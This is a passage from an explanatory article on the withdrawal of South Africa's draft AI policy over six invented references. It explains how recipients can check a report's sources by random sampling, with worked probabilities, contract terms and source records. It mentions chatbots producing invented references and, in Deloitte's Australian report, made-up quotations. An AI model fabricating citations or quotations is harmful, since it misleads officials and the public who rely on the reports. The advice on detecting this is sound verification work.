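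Malatsi said in May that much of the draft's content had not been seriously challenged, according to Polity's *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (2026). However, the draft had drawn some serious criticism that did not depend on whether its references were genuine. The technology investor Stafford Masie had argued that it put regulation ahead of investment in infrastructure, and McCrindle had argued that it did not address whether South African law applies to global technology companies.

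Withdrawing the whole draft over six references was reasonable in late April, because the department didn't know how ChatGPT had been used or whether the other 61 references were sound. It could have deleted the six, along with any claims that depended on them, and continued the consultation, but people would have been commenting on a text that might still change. That uncertainty doesn't explain why a new draft should take most of a year.

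Sometimes officials had already made a decision before the false reference appeared, so it can't have influenced them. The Home Affairs list seems to be an example. The harm then falls on the people asked to comment on a proposal, who may give it more credit because it appears to rest on research.

### Checking a report before using it

Someone who receives a report with 60 references probably won't check them all, but a few hours' work can catch most serious problems. The reader should start with the main recommendations, trace the facts each one depends on, and check every source behind those facts, including whether it supports the claim. A false reference behind a spending proposal could matter much more than one in the background chapter.

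The reader can then check a random sample of the rest. Picking references that look odd is worth doing as well, but invented ones often look ordinary, so the sample should come from a random number generator. Suppose 6 of the 60 references are invented and the reader checks 15 chosen at random, leaving 45 unchecked. The sample misses all six only if every one of them is among those 45. The chance of that is

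(45/60) × (44/59) × (43/58) × (42/57) × (41/56) × (40/55) ≈ 0.16

The sample therefore has an 84% chance of including at least one invented reference. South Africa's draft had six invented references among 67, so a sample of 15 would have had an 80% chance of including at least one. If a careful check of each reference takes five minutes, checking 15 takes an hour and a quarter.

If only one of the 60 references is invented, the chance of finding it falls to 15/60, or 25%. The reader would have to check 57 references to have a 95% chance of finding it. Sampling is therefore a good way to detect a report in which nobody checked the references, but it is unreliable for finding a single error.

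A clean sample doesn't show that the whole list is genuine. If 15 random references out of 60 are all real, the reader can be 95% confident only that fewer than 10 of the 60 are invented. If even one of the 15 is invented, it makes sense to stop sampling and send the report back for a full check.

Dividing the list first can make the sample more effective. Suppose 20 of the 60 references are letters and submissions in the department's own files, which a clerk can confirm directly. If all six invented references are among the other 40, a sample of 15 from those has a 95% chance of including at least one.

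Much of this work could fall to whoever wrote the report. The client or department can require a link or copy for each source, with the passage that supports the claim and its page number. A writer who has read the sources can supply these fairly quickly, but one who pasted in a chatbot's list has to look for works that may not exist. The recipient still has to find some of the quoted passages in the sources, because a model can also make up quotations, as happened in Deloitte's Australian report. For a consultancy report, the client should put this requirement in the contract and hold back part of the fee until the checks are complete.

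A last safeguard is to ask for a record of who opened each source, when, and what they found, including the sources they couldn't obtain. Malatsi complained that nobody had told him some of the references could not be verified. Such a record would have shown him, before the draft went to Cabinet, that nobody had opened six of the 67 sources listed.
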